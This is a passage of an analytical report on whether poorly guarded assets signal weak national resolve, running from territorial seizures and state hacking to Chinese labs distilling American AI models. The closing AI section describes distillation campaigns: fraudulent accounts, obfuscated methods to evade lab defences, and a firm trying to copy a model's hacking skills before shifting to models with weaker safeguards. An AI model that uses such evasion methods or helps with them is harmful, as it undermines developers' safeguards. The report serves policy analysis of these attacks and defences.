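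Putin also had more direct evidence of what the United States would do. It had sent no troops to Ukraine after Russia took Crimea, and in December 2021 Biden said publicly that sending them to defend the country was "not on the table". Putin therefore had little need to infer from Afghanistan whether the United States would fight. The withdrawal could still have affected Russian estimates of other things, such as how long Americans would pay for Ukraine's defence or how competently Washington would organise its allies.

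Harvey and Mitton draw on George Downs and Michael Jones's argument that when a great power abandons a partner, the states with most reason to worry are those that think it values them about as much as it valued that partner. By this reasoning, Western Europeans would have learned little about NATO's promises to them from a NATO failure in Kosovo. The argument also helps to explain why Patrushev chose Afghanistan. He was saying that Ukraine, like Afghanistan, was a partner Washington could do without. An adversary that accepted his comparison might have attacked Ukraine with more confidence, but it would have learned much less about American promises to Poland.

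### What the challenger thinks the dispute is about

Challengers in these cases drew the clearest inferences from retreats they thought were of the same kind as the dispute they were considering. Costa Méndez saw Suez, Rhodesia and the Falklands as colonial questions. Saddam's comparison between Lebanon and Kuwait was looser, but in both he was asking how many deaths Americans would accept. The link between Syria and Crimea is the weakest, since the comparison came mostly from American critics and no Russian leader is known to have made it.

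A defender may not know which of its disputes an adversary will group together. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo observe that Argentina learned after invading that the British did not consider the Falklands a colony. The islanders were British and wanted to remain so, and most people in Britain saw the landing as an attack on their own country. British governments had given up colonies for decades without any idea that Argentina was grouping the Falklands with them.

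## Whether weak protection is read as weak will

When a state backs down in response to a demand, others learn something about what it will fight for. But leaving something valuable badly guarded may not be a response to anyone's demand. Officials may not know about the weakness, or may have put off fixing it to save money, and they may still be quite willing to punish anyone who exploits it.

Observers sometimes treat poor protection as evidence of weak will, as Argentine newspapers did when Britain announced the withdrawal of HMS *Endurance*. But that was a government's public decision, and it reduced protection that Argentina was used to. Most weak protection is unannounced, and outsiders find it by looking for a way in.

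### Two explanations for the same theft

A thief who takes a badly guarded asset may have concluded that the owner would not respond, in which case the poor protection damaged the owner's reputation for resolve. But the thief may have concluded only that the theft would work, which could leave that reputation intact.

Suppose an asset is worth 100 to a thief, an attempt to steal it costs 10, and punishment would cost the thief another 60. If *s* is the chance that the theft succeeds and *r* is the chance that the owner punishes it, the thief's average gain is

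100*s* − 60*r* − 10.

| Target | Thief expects punishment half the time | Thief expects punishment one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Well guarded (30 percent chance of success) | −10 | +8 |
| Poorly guarded (70 percent chance of success) | +30 | +48 |

The thief attacks the poorly guarded target in both columns, so a theft there isn't evidence of what the thief thinks of the owner's will. An attack on the well-guarded target is evidence that the thief doubts the owner's will, because otherwise the thief wouldn't attempt it.

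Thieves' later behavior can help show whether they see weak will or only weak protection. If they think an owner is irresolute, they should begin to attack its well-guarded systems too, or challenge it over other matters. If they have only found a gap, they should stop or go elsewhere once the owner closes it. Punishing one thief while leaving the gap open should discourage others who had expected no response, but should have little effect on those who already expected some punishment and thought the prize was worth it.

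Timing is also useful evidence, since a theft that began before the owner had failed to punish anything can't be a reaction to that failure. Records of the thief's deliberations would be better evidence, but intelligence services rarely release them.

### What governments learn from conduct at home

Weak protection would damage a reputation for resolve only if foreign governments judged a country's willingness to fight by conduct that has little to do with foreign policy. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that they sometimes do. Their leading example is President Reagan's dismissal of 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in August 1981. His national security adviser, Richard Allen, called it "Reagan's first foreign policy decision", and the columnist William Safire thought it would help deter the Soviet Union by giving Reagan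 a reputation for strength.

Those remarks show what Americans expected Soviet leaders to think, but there is less evidence of what Soviet leaders did think. An aide to Tip O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker of the House, reported that Soviet officials whom O'Neill met in Moscow were impressed. That is an American's account of what hosts told a visiting politician, and it does not show that Soviet policy changed.

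Goldfien and colleagues explain the effect with a variant of the chain-store model in which the defender's first decision may be domestic. They add *α*, the chance that the leader is as sensitive to the costs of the domestic decision as to the costs of war, and *θ*, how much the domestic decision matters to the leader compared with an international crisis. If either is too low, observers learn nothing useful about the leader's resolve. Once both are high enough, observers learn more as either rises.

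How much a decision reveals about a leader's resolve depends on its importance. An irresolute leader, like the weak chain store, may fight over a minor foreign dispute just to impress later challengers, but a leader who faces a mass protest is too worried about losing power to think about impressing foreigners. In theory, a domestic decision can therefore reveal at least as much as a past crisis. Goldfien and colleagues suggest that President Obama showed resolve in this way in 2013, when he let the federal government shut down rather than make budget concessions, only weeks after calling off air strikes on Syria.

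A June 2021 experiment tested the theory on 1,878 people recruited online. Participants read about Arcadia, a fictional autocracy that might send its navy to occupy the Topaz Sea if the United States imposed a blockade there. Each participant saw five profiles of possible Arcadian leaders and judged whether each leader would send the navy. The profiles varied randomly in four domestic choices and in whether the leader had fought in an earlier crisis.

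| Leader's past choice | Increase in the chance that participants expected force |
|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 points |
| Used violence against protesters | 24 points |
| Took power in a coup | 11 points |
| Refused to compromise over health care | 7 points |
| Went ahead with a controversial speech | About 2 points |

Each figure compares leaders who made that choice with leaders who made the milder one. The effects of violence against protesters and fighting in a crisis were statistically indistinguishable. The effect of the speech disappeared when Goldfien and colleagues used the full six-point scale of answers instead of dividing them into likely and unlikely.

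A smaller experiment in January 2022, with 486 people, replaced Arcadia with China, the Topaz Sea with the South China Sea, and the coup with a response to terrorism. The leader could release prisoners, order a lawful police campaign, or have police burn down a village thought to shelter terrorists. A lawful campaign improved the leader's reputation for resolve, and burning the village improved it more. Violence against protesters or villagers had about two thirds of the effect of standing firm in a border dispute with India, or about 80 percent on the six-point scale. The speech had no detectable effect.

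These results support the idea that observers learn about a leader's character from events at home, but neither experiment tested whether observers learn much from poor security. The leader made every choice in the profiles, mostly in response to an opponent. Better security usually takes money and causes inconvenience, burdens that have little in common with those of war, and a national leader may never think about a particular unprotected network. Under the model, such neglect would probably fall below both thresholds, though a president's public decision to abandon a security programme might reach at least one.

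Weak protection is also poor evidence of weak will if resolute states guard their networks nearly as badly as irresolute ones. In the earlier example, one retreat lowered the estimated chance that a state was resolute from 0.55 to 0.28. Suppose that 70 percent of resolute states and 80 percent of irresolute ones leave important networks badly guarded. An observer who discovers a badly guarded network should then lower that estimate only from 0.55 to 0.52.

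### Seizures of lightly defended territory

Undefended land is the best-documented kind of gap outside computing. The political scientist Dan Altman studies the fait accompli, in which a state takes something limited and hopes the owner will accept the loss rather than fight. In a 2017 article, *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, he counted 112 land grabs that seized territory between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 public threats that persuaded a state to hand territory over. Challengers who wanted land usually took it without first testing the owner's resolve by making a demand.

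*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts to seize small regions did not. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small territory and tried to avoid war, increasingly choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

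Altman argues that states take undefended land because seizing it is less likely to provoke a war, not just because it is easy. An empty island has no soldiers to kill, and deaths make it much harder for the owner to let the matter go. In the formula for the thief's gain, an unguarded target can therefore have a lower *r* as well as a higher *s*. The challenger can believe that this particular theft would go unpunished without thinking the owner irresolute in general.

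A post without troops may also suggest that the owner does not value the place, since governments tend to station troops where they have most to lose. This inference is about the owner's interests, and it would not apply to places the owner has taken care to defend.

Argentina ordered its troops to avoid killing British defenders when they landed in the Falklands in 1982, and none died in the landing. Britain fought anyway. Dan Altman's new book examines 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to a notice of the book, the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), miscalculated seizures of this kind have started many wars since 1945. The weak protection of these territories was a poor predictor of how their owners would respond.

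Some seizures have little to do with the owner. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the land's material or ethnic value explains few attempted seizures since 1945. They think states more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", and they trace many of these attempts to officers pursuing their own careers. An ambitious officer needs a target he can take, and an undefended one suits him regardless of its owner's reputation.

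Research on tripwire forces comes closer to separating the two explanations. A tripwire is a garrison too small to stop an invasion. It is meant to be strong evidence of will, because an attack would kill the protector's soldiers and bring the protector into the war. Poast and Reiter's *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (2021) finds such forces surprisingly ineffective. Attackers still strike if they expect to win quickly and present the protector with a fait accompli. Their longer article, *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), advises a government that sends troops to send enough to shift the local balance of power.

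If they are right, attackers pay more attention to the obstacle than to what it signals. Slack disagrees, arguing in a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation that scholars have underestimated the political power of a small force and that such a force can deter a conventional war under certain conditions. The comparison is also hard to make fairly because protectors tend to send tripwires to places already in danger.

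### The attack on Sony

Computer networks give a state many more unguarded things to take than land does. They also raise the question, rare in disputes over land, of whether a government will respond when the victim is a private company.

In November 2014 hackers destroyed data on thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published its private emails and unreleased films. They demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un, and threatened cinemas that planned to show it. Sony cancelled the release but later offered the film online and in some cinemas. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea. President Obama said Sony had made a mistake by giving in, and he promised a proportional response. On 2 January 2015 the United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten individuals.

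Anyone who inferred from Sony's weak security that Washington would do nothing was wrong. Obama made Sony's dispute a matter of national policy after the company had backed down, though he limited his commitment by calling the attack "cybervandalism" rather than war.

The punishment did not stop North Korean hacking. American prosecutors later accused the same group of stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and of releasing WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in 2017. *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller 2020) reports that by 2020 North Korea had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes by hacking banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

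This is at best weak evidence that thieves respond to opportunity and not to shows of will, because North Korea was already under heavy sanctions and a few more did it little harm. Its leaders could have believed that the United States would always respond and still have thought two billion dollars worth the penalty.

### The theft of American personnel files

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which manages records on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had copied the personnel files of about 4.2 million people. It then found they had also taken records from background checks on 21.5 million people, including details that a foreign intelligence service could use to identify or blackmail American officials. The office's inspector general had warned about its poor security for years.

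American officials privately blamed China, but several regarded the theft as ordinary espionage. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and added that the United States would have done the same given the chance. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the shame was America's for failing to protect the files. Others in the administration wanted to retaliate. The New York Times reported in July that Obama had decided to respond but that his advisers had not agreed on how.

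If Chinese officials believed Clapper, they had little reason to think the muted response showed weak will. A government that spies on others, however resolute, has an interest in not treating spying as an attack. The intruders had also been inside the network for more than a year before the disclosure, so the response can't have encouraged this theft, though it might have encouraged others.

Fischerkeller describes the theft as a fait accompli, because China kept what it had gained when the United States chose not to escalate. Unlike seized land, the information in the files could not be taken back once China had it. By the time the United States learned of the theft, it could only decide whether to punish China.

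### The Obama–Xi agreement

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets that would help its companies compete. The promise did not cover spying for government purposes, so the theft of the personnel files would not have broken it.

Chinese intrusions into companies did fall. The security company FireEye counted 60 break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. One explanation is that China feared punishment. A few weeks before the summit, American newspapers had reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese firms that benefited from stolen secrets. Better protection can't easily explain so large a fall, since American companies had not become impenetrable in three years. If threats caused it, then how much thieves steal depends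 on the punishment they expect as well as on what they can reach.

However, FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The Justice Department had indicted five Chinese military officers that May for hacking American companies, so fear of punishment could explain the early fall too. But Xi was also campaigning against corruption and tightening control of the armed forces, which would have made it harder for officers to steal secrets for private profit. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and some groups may have become better at hiding.

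The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China may have thought it had less to lose. That would fit Press's current calculus theory, which predicts that a government responds to threats but judges them by how much harm they would do at the time. This explanation doesn't require China to have changed its mind about American resolve in 2015 or in 2018.

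### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is the American name for a group of Chinese hackers that spent years breaking into telephone and internet companies in the United States and elsewhere. According to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025), the group also entered a US state's Army National Guard network. It reportedly reached the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

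In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration sanctioned a Chinese company that it said was directly involved in Salt Typhoon. The Trump administration planned to go further and sanction China's Ministry of State Security, but in December the Financial Times reported that the administration had halted the plan so as not to endanger a trade truce with Beijing. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) adds that the administration had not publicly responded to any of the past year's Chinese attacks on government agencies. In November, the Federal Communications Commission voted to withdraw security rules for telephone companies that it had adopted because of Salt Typhoon.

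This case is more like a retreat than the theft of the personnel files was. The administration had prepared a punishment but dropped it because China might retaliate. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that the United States had made itself "into a big target", though he said that earlier administrations had often softened their treatment of China during trade negotiations.

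Chinese officials could attribute American restraint to China's leverage over rare earths rather than to a lack of will. China supplies most of the world's refined rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and the truce kept exports going. In the simple rule that a state fights when *pv* > *c*, this dependence raises *c*, what the United States would lose by fighting. A government that reasons this way should expect further restraint while its leverage lasts, but it has learned little about what the United States would do once it had other suppliers, and nothing that would help a country without rare earths.

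Nobody could yet have measured the effect in December 2025. The intrusions came before the decision, so it can't explain them. Researchers would need to compare Chinese activity before and after the decision, which is slow because intrusions take a long time to detect. Fischerkeller cites a 2013 estimate by the security company Mandiant that Chinese thieves of intellectual property stayed inside a network for 356 days on average. An increase that began the week after the decision might not appear in counts of detected intrusions until a year later.

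### Does restraint invite more intrusion?

The strategists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think the United States made itself vulnerable by waiting. They are the best-known advocates of persistent engagement, an approach that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted in 2018. The command tries to disrupt intruders continuously, on foreign networks as well as American ones, instead of threatening to punish them afterwards. According to Lawfare, the idea comes from a 2017 article in which the two men argued that deterrence is futile in cyberspace because everyone is connected and constantly interacting.

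The claim that restraint invites intrusion resembles Truman's but rests on a different mechanism. Fischerkeller (2023), in *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, says that nuclear security "rests in the mind of your adversary", while security in cyberspace depends on keeping the initiative. In his 2020 article he borrows Altman's idea of the fait accompli, but argues that challengers in cyberspace exploit flaws in the technology itself, which clearer warnings would not remove, rather than the unclear red lines they exploit on land. On this account, a passive state suffers more intrusions because nobody is obstructing the intruders, whether or not they doubt its resolve.

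His best example is a flaw in Microsoft Windows that became public in April 2017 under the name EternalBlue. Within seven months, different hackers had used it to spread WannaCry and a destructive program called NotPetya, to steal from bank customers, and to secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The United States and Britain blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia. The victims were in dozens of countries with very different reputations, but they all had the unrepaired flaw.

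Fischerkeller concludes that defenders should find and close such gaps before anyone uses them. In January 2020, for instance, the National Security Agency told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows 10, and Microsoft repaired it. This approach is close to deterrence by denial, though he avoids the term. He also supports offensive operations and praises Cyber Command for reportedly disrupting a Russian propaganda operation during the 2018 American elections.

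Beliefs about will matter again if persistent engagement is meant to produce lasting restraint. *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) uses "agreed competition" to mean the unspoken limits that rivals observe short of war. If an opponent can learn where those limits are from regular resistance, it can presumably also learn from regular passivity that they are loose. This is much closer to an argument about reputation. *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, by Fischerkeller and co-authors, also gives deterrence a role alongside defence and persistence.

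Their critics doubt that opponents are learning limits at all. *Policy Roundtable*, by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, debates whether cyber conflict is an intelligence contest, and the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that it largely is. In an intelligence contest, rival services steal information, protect their own and try to corrupt the other side's. Success means keeping the opponent ignorant, whereas in an arms race a state wants its opponent to see its strength. The contest need not end, and it can go on even when leaders are unsure what they want.

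It seems to follow that threats will have little effect on espionage. A government spies on a resolute opponent at least as eagerly as on an irresolute one, because it fears the resolute one more. Fischerkeller and Harknett reply that computers have changed more than the quantity of spying, because a campaign that takes a little from thousands of companies can alter the balance of power in a way that stealing one diplomat's papers could not. Fischerkeller cites estimates that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs the American economy between $250 billion and $600 billion a year.

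The record since 2018 does not clearly favour persistent engagement. If passivity had been the main problem, large intrusions should have become rarer, but in December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had entered several federal departments through SolarWinds software, and Salt Typhoon followed. Fischerkeller could answer that the United States never engaged persistently enough, and he complained in 2020 that much of its policy still reacted to losses. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing how many intrusions Cyber Command prevented. Constant contact may also fail to settle into a balance if either side wants dominance, according to an essay in Lawfare. The spiral model describes the same risk from firmness.

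Both camps think states show some restraint in cyberspace. Fischerkeller writes that states routinely avoid cyber operations that could justify armed retaliation. Rovner notes that foreign hackers appear to have prepared for attacks on American infrastructure, and suggests that the risks have kept them from going further. If years of largely unpunished espionage had persuaded Russia or China that the United States would not fight over anything, they would have had less reason to be careful. But Russia and China may simply have seen no benefit in cutting off an opponent's electricity in peacetime, and the preparations could be meant for a war in which they would no longer hold back.

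## What has been taken from AI labs and how the United States responded

The US government was slow to punish anyone for taking technology from American AI labs. If a slow response invites more taking, as Truman's argument implies, the taking should have grown while the government did little and slowed once it acted. We can test this roughly if we separate the different kinds of loss. An employee can leave with trade secrets, an intruder can copy a model's weights, and a rival can distil a model by training its own on that model's outputs.

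There appears to be no public record of a foreign government stealing a frontier model's weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed hackers and propaganda groups it tracks, according to its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). That is only what one company saw in one year, and a careful thief might go unnoticed. Google also suggests that a rival might not bother to break in because it can distil a model through the access that AI companies sell.

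### The Ding case

The best-proven loss is a theft of trade secrets, because a court has tested the evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand confidential pages about the company's AI technology to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. American authorities arrested him the following March.

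In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. A federal judge overturned the espionage conviction on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Ding had applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government and had written that he wanted to help China build competitive computing power, but the judge did not consider this sufficient. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After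 IP Theft Trial*. The trade secret conviction stands, and Ding is appealing it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with the case: Ding's company; MiraclePlus, which invests in Chinese start-ups; and three of MiraclePlus's funds and affiliates. A law signed in January 2023 requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or profit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. The sanctions in this case were fairly mild, since they mainly stop Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or bonds.

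Ding's arrest came about three months after he downloaded the files, and the sanctions came another two and a half years later. One case can't show whether that delay encouraged other insiders to do the same, because nobody knows how many did so before or after. The case is also poor evidence of what the Chinese government thought of American resolve, since the court found no proof that Ding was working for it.

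### Distillation up to February 2026

Distillation has been much more common, and its legal status is less clear. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation is not illegal and that developers in other countries also use it. The objection is to distilling models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not offer its Claude models commercially in China.

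Some of the early work was done openly. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and using them to help train a model made by Alibaba. They presumably didn't expect a penalty, since they published their method, but they also don't seem to have seen the work as a challenge to the United States.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American models at a much lower reported cost. OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon afterwards, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a memo on 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from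 a Washington research institute, says the memo described activity that had continued throughout the previous year. The US government had announced no penalty for it in that time.

This fits the idea that inaction invites more taking, but DeepSeek started before there was any inaction on distillation to learn from. American agencies date its campaign to at least late 2024, before OpenAI had complained. However, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* mentions a long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property, and a company that knew this history might still have expected to get away with distillation.

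Google published its findings on the same day as OpenAI's memo. It described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy the reasoning ability of its Gemini models in languages other than English. Google attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, not specifically to China. A firm in a friendly country has no obvious reason to care whether the United States would fight over Taiwan, so some of this copying would probably have happened however resolute the United States looked.

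Anthropic gave the most detailed figures eleven days later. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

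### What Washington did

The government's public response began in April. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. As Just Security explains, the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would create a public list of them. Officials would then decide whether to add those companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The president could also freeze their property.

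The next day the White House released a memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The administration promised to share information with companies and help them develop defences, but it promised only to "explore a range of measures" to punish those responsible. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing.

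Some of the delay had little to do with resolve. A Just Security article reports that the labs were sharing little information about distillation with one another because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. It also argues that leaving sanctions optional gives the president more leverage, since he can offer to withhold them if the targeted companies stop.

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, China threatened countermeasures if the United States imposed sanctions, as China Daily reported in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

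On 5 August four senators from both parties introduced the BLADE Act, which is similar to the House bill. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, says the act would direct the executive branch to expose the foreign entities involved and would authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them. There was no sign by early December that either bill had become law.

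### The joint advisory

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the government's most specific accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

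Even if Beijing knew of the campaigns, it may not have ordered them. AsiaOne reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry but do not instruct companies to distil American models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published two days after the advisory, reports that Moonshot had been secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. If Beijing had been closely supervising the campaigns, it probably would not have let that data reach an American company.

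The agencies also claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. People familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, telling Reuters that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. A supporter of sanctions had written in Just Security after the April measures that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular lab.

The advisory is unreliable on exact dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic and OpenAI released those two models in the second half of 2025, months after R1 came out. Such errors make it hard to compare the campaigns with American policy month by month.

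Its three immediate recommendations were that companies detect suspicious use, alter their responses to suspected distillers, and share intelligence. It announced no penalty. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the United States had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation. No listing or sanction for distillation had been reported by the end of November. The October sanctions in the Ding case were for a different kind of theft.

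A Commerce Department rule did affect some of the same companies. It requires a licence before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The department was closing a gap in its chip controls and did not describe the rule as a punishment for distillation. The rule took effect on 19 November, during a summit in Shenzhen at which Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet. A year earlier, the administration had dropped its planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade truce.

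### Whether the campaigns grew

Anthropic's two disclosures are the only public figures that allow any comparison over time.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
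| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total, and almost all of them came after the April memorandum and the diplomatic warnings. Those warnings named DeepSeek and Moonshot but carried no penalties, and they clearly did not stop either company, since both had much larger numbers in September.

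Anthropic did not say what period its February figures cover, so the rates can't be compared directly. But in July DeepSeek was making about 860,000 exchanges a day, enough to reach its February total in a little over four hours. Moonshot, at its own July rate, would have taken about two weeks to reach its February total. Either DeepSeek's campaign had grown enormously or Anthropic had missed nearly all of it earlier.

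The second possibility is hard to rule out, because Anthropic strengthened its detection systems during the year. If distillers made 100 million exchanges in each of two periods, and a company identified 16 percent of them in the first and 80 percent in the second, its published count would rise fivefold even though the number of exchanges stayed the same. Attribution is also uncertain in some cases, since Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's fraudulent accounts were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

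The models had also become more valuable to copy. In the earlier formula for a thief's gain, attacking a well-guarded target was worth −10 to a thief who expected punishment half the time and a prize of 100. If the prize doubles to 200, the same attack is worth +20, even if the thief's view of the owner's resolve stays the same. The advisory says Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest public models, to train its Kimi K3. MiniMax's switch to a new model within a day also suggests that distillers were watching product releases closely. There is no record of a comparable reaction to an announcement from Washington.

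### The fall in October

The trend seemed to reverse on 12 October. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The company had concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that in the company's experiment, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a standard programming test, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some blocked requests.

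This is the largest recorded fall, and it came before the United States had punished any company for distillation. The safeguards seem either to have deterred distillers by making success less likely or simply to have blocked them. The published figure can't distinguish between the two because it measures how much distillers obtained, not how often they tried. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's measure as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". If the September advisory had frightened Chinese companies, attempts should have fallen too. The figure would also miss any distiller that had learned to avoid detection.

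Some outside evidence suggests that the safeguards worked. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of a new flagship model, partly because of increasingly effective defences against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter. The same person expected the new computing rule to delay the model further. Anthropic argued in February that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so it will now be harder to tell the effects of better defences from those of scarcer chips.

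| American step in 2026 | What followed | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| February: companies publish their accusations | Xiaomi ran a campaign in March and April | Xiaomi had attracted many users with a free trial, whose conversations it could replay through Claude |
| April: memorandum and diplomatic warnings | Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges, nearly all from May to July | Stronger models and better detection |
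| September: joint advisory | Anthropic reported in October that distillers were getting 90 to 99 percent less data | New safeguards, some in force from the end of August |
| November: limits on overseas computing | Z.AI's late model may slip into 2027 | Safeguards had already delayed it |

Z.AI's earlier choice of targets is more informative than the totals. Anthropic says Z.AI first tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable, then gave up because that model's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.AI's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Differences in protection can explain this preference, but a low opinion of American resolve can't, because the same government stood behind all three models. Such an opinion could still have affected how much Z.AI was willing to distil in total.

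Just Security's article argues that private defences cannot change Chinese labs' incentives and that only the government can impose serious enough consequences to do so. The October figures suggest that the article underrates private defences, at least for one company's models. Anthropic itself warned that distillers would turn to less protected rivals, as Z.AI had done, and urged other developers to adopt similar measures. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, took the success of such defences as a reason for less government intervention.

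The companies had commercial reasons both to publicise distillation and to stay silent about it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. It also supports export controls, and argued in its February post that distillation strengthened the case for them, because restricting access to chips would also limit how much Chinese labs could distil. Ars Technica observed in *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) that Google's report cast the company as both victim and hero. But distillers pay for what they use, and Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning them away. A lab might therefore tolerate distillation while it needed the income and publicise it once it wanted protection from Washington. The published counts would then depend on the lab's interests as well as on the campaigns themselves.

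The House bill would require the executive branch to assess the campaigns every year for three years. If the assessments used the same method each time and counted attempts as well as data lost, they would provide a much better test of whether Chinese companies respond to American penalties.

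## Whether poor lab security would be read as irresolution

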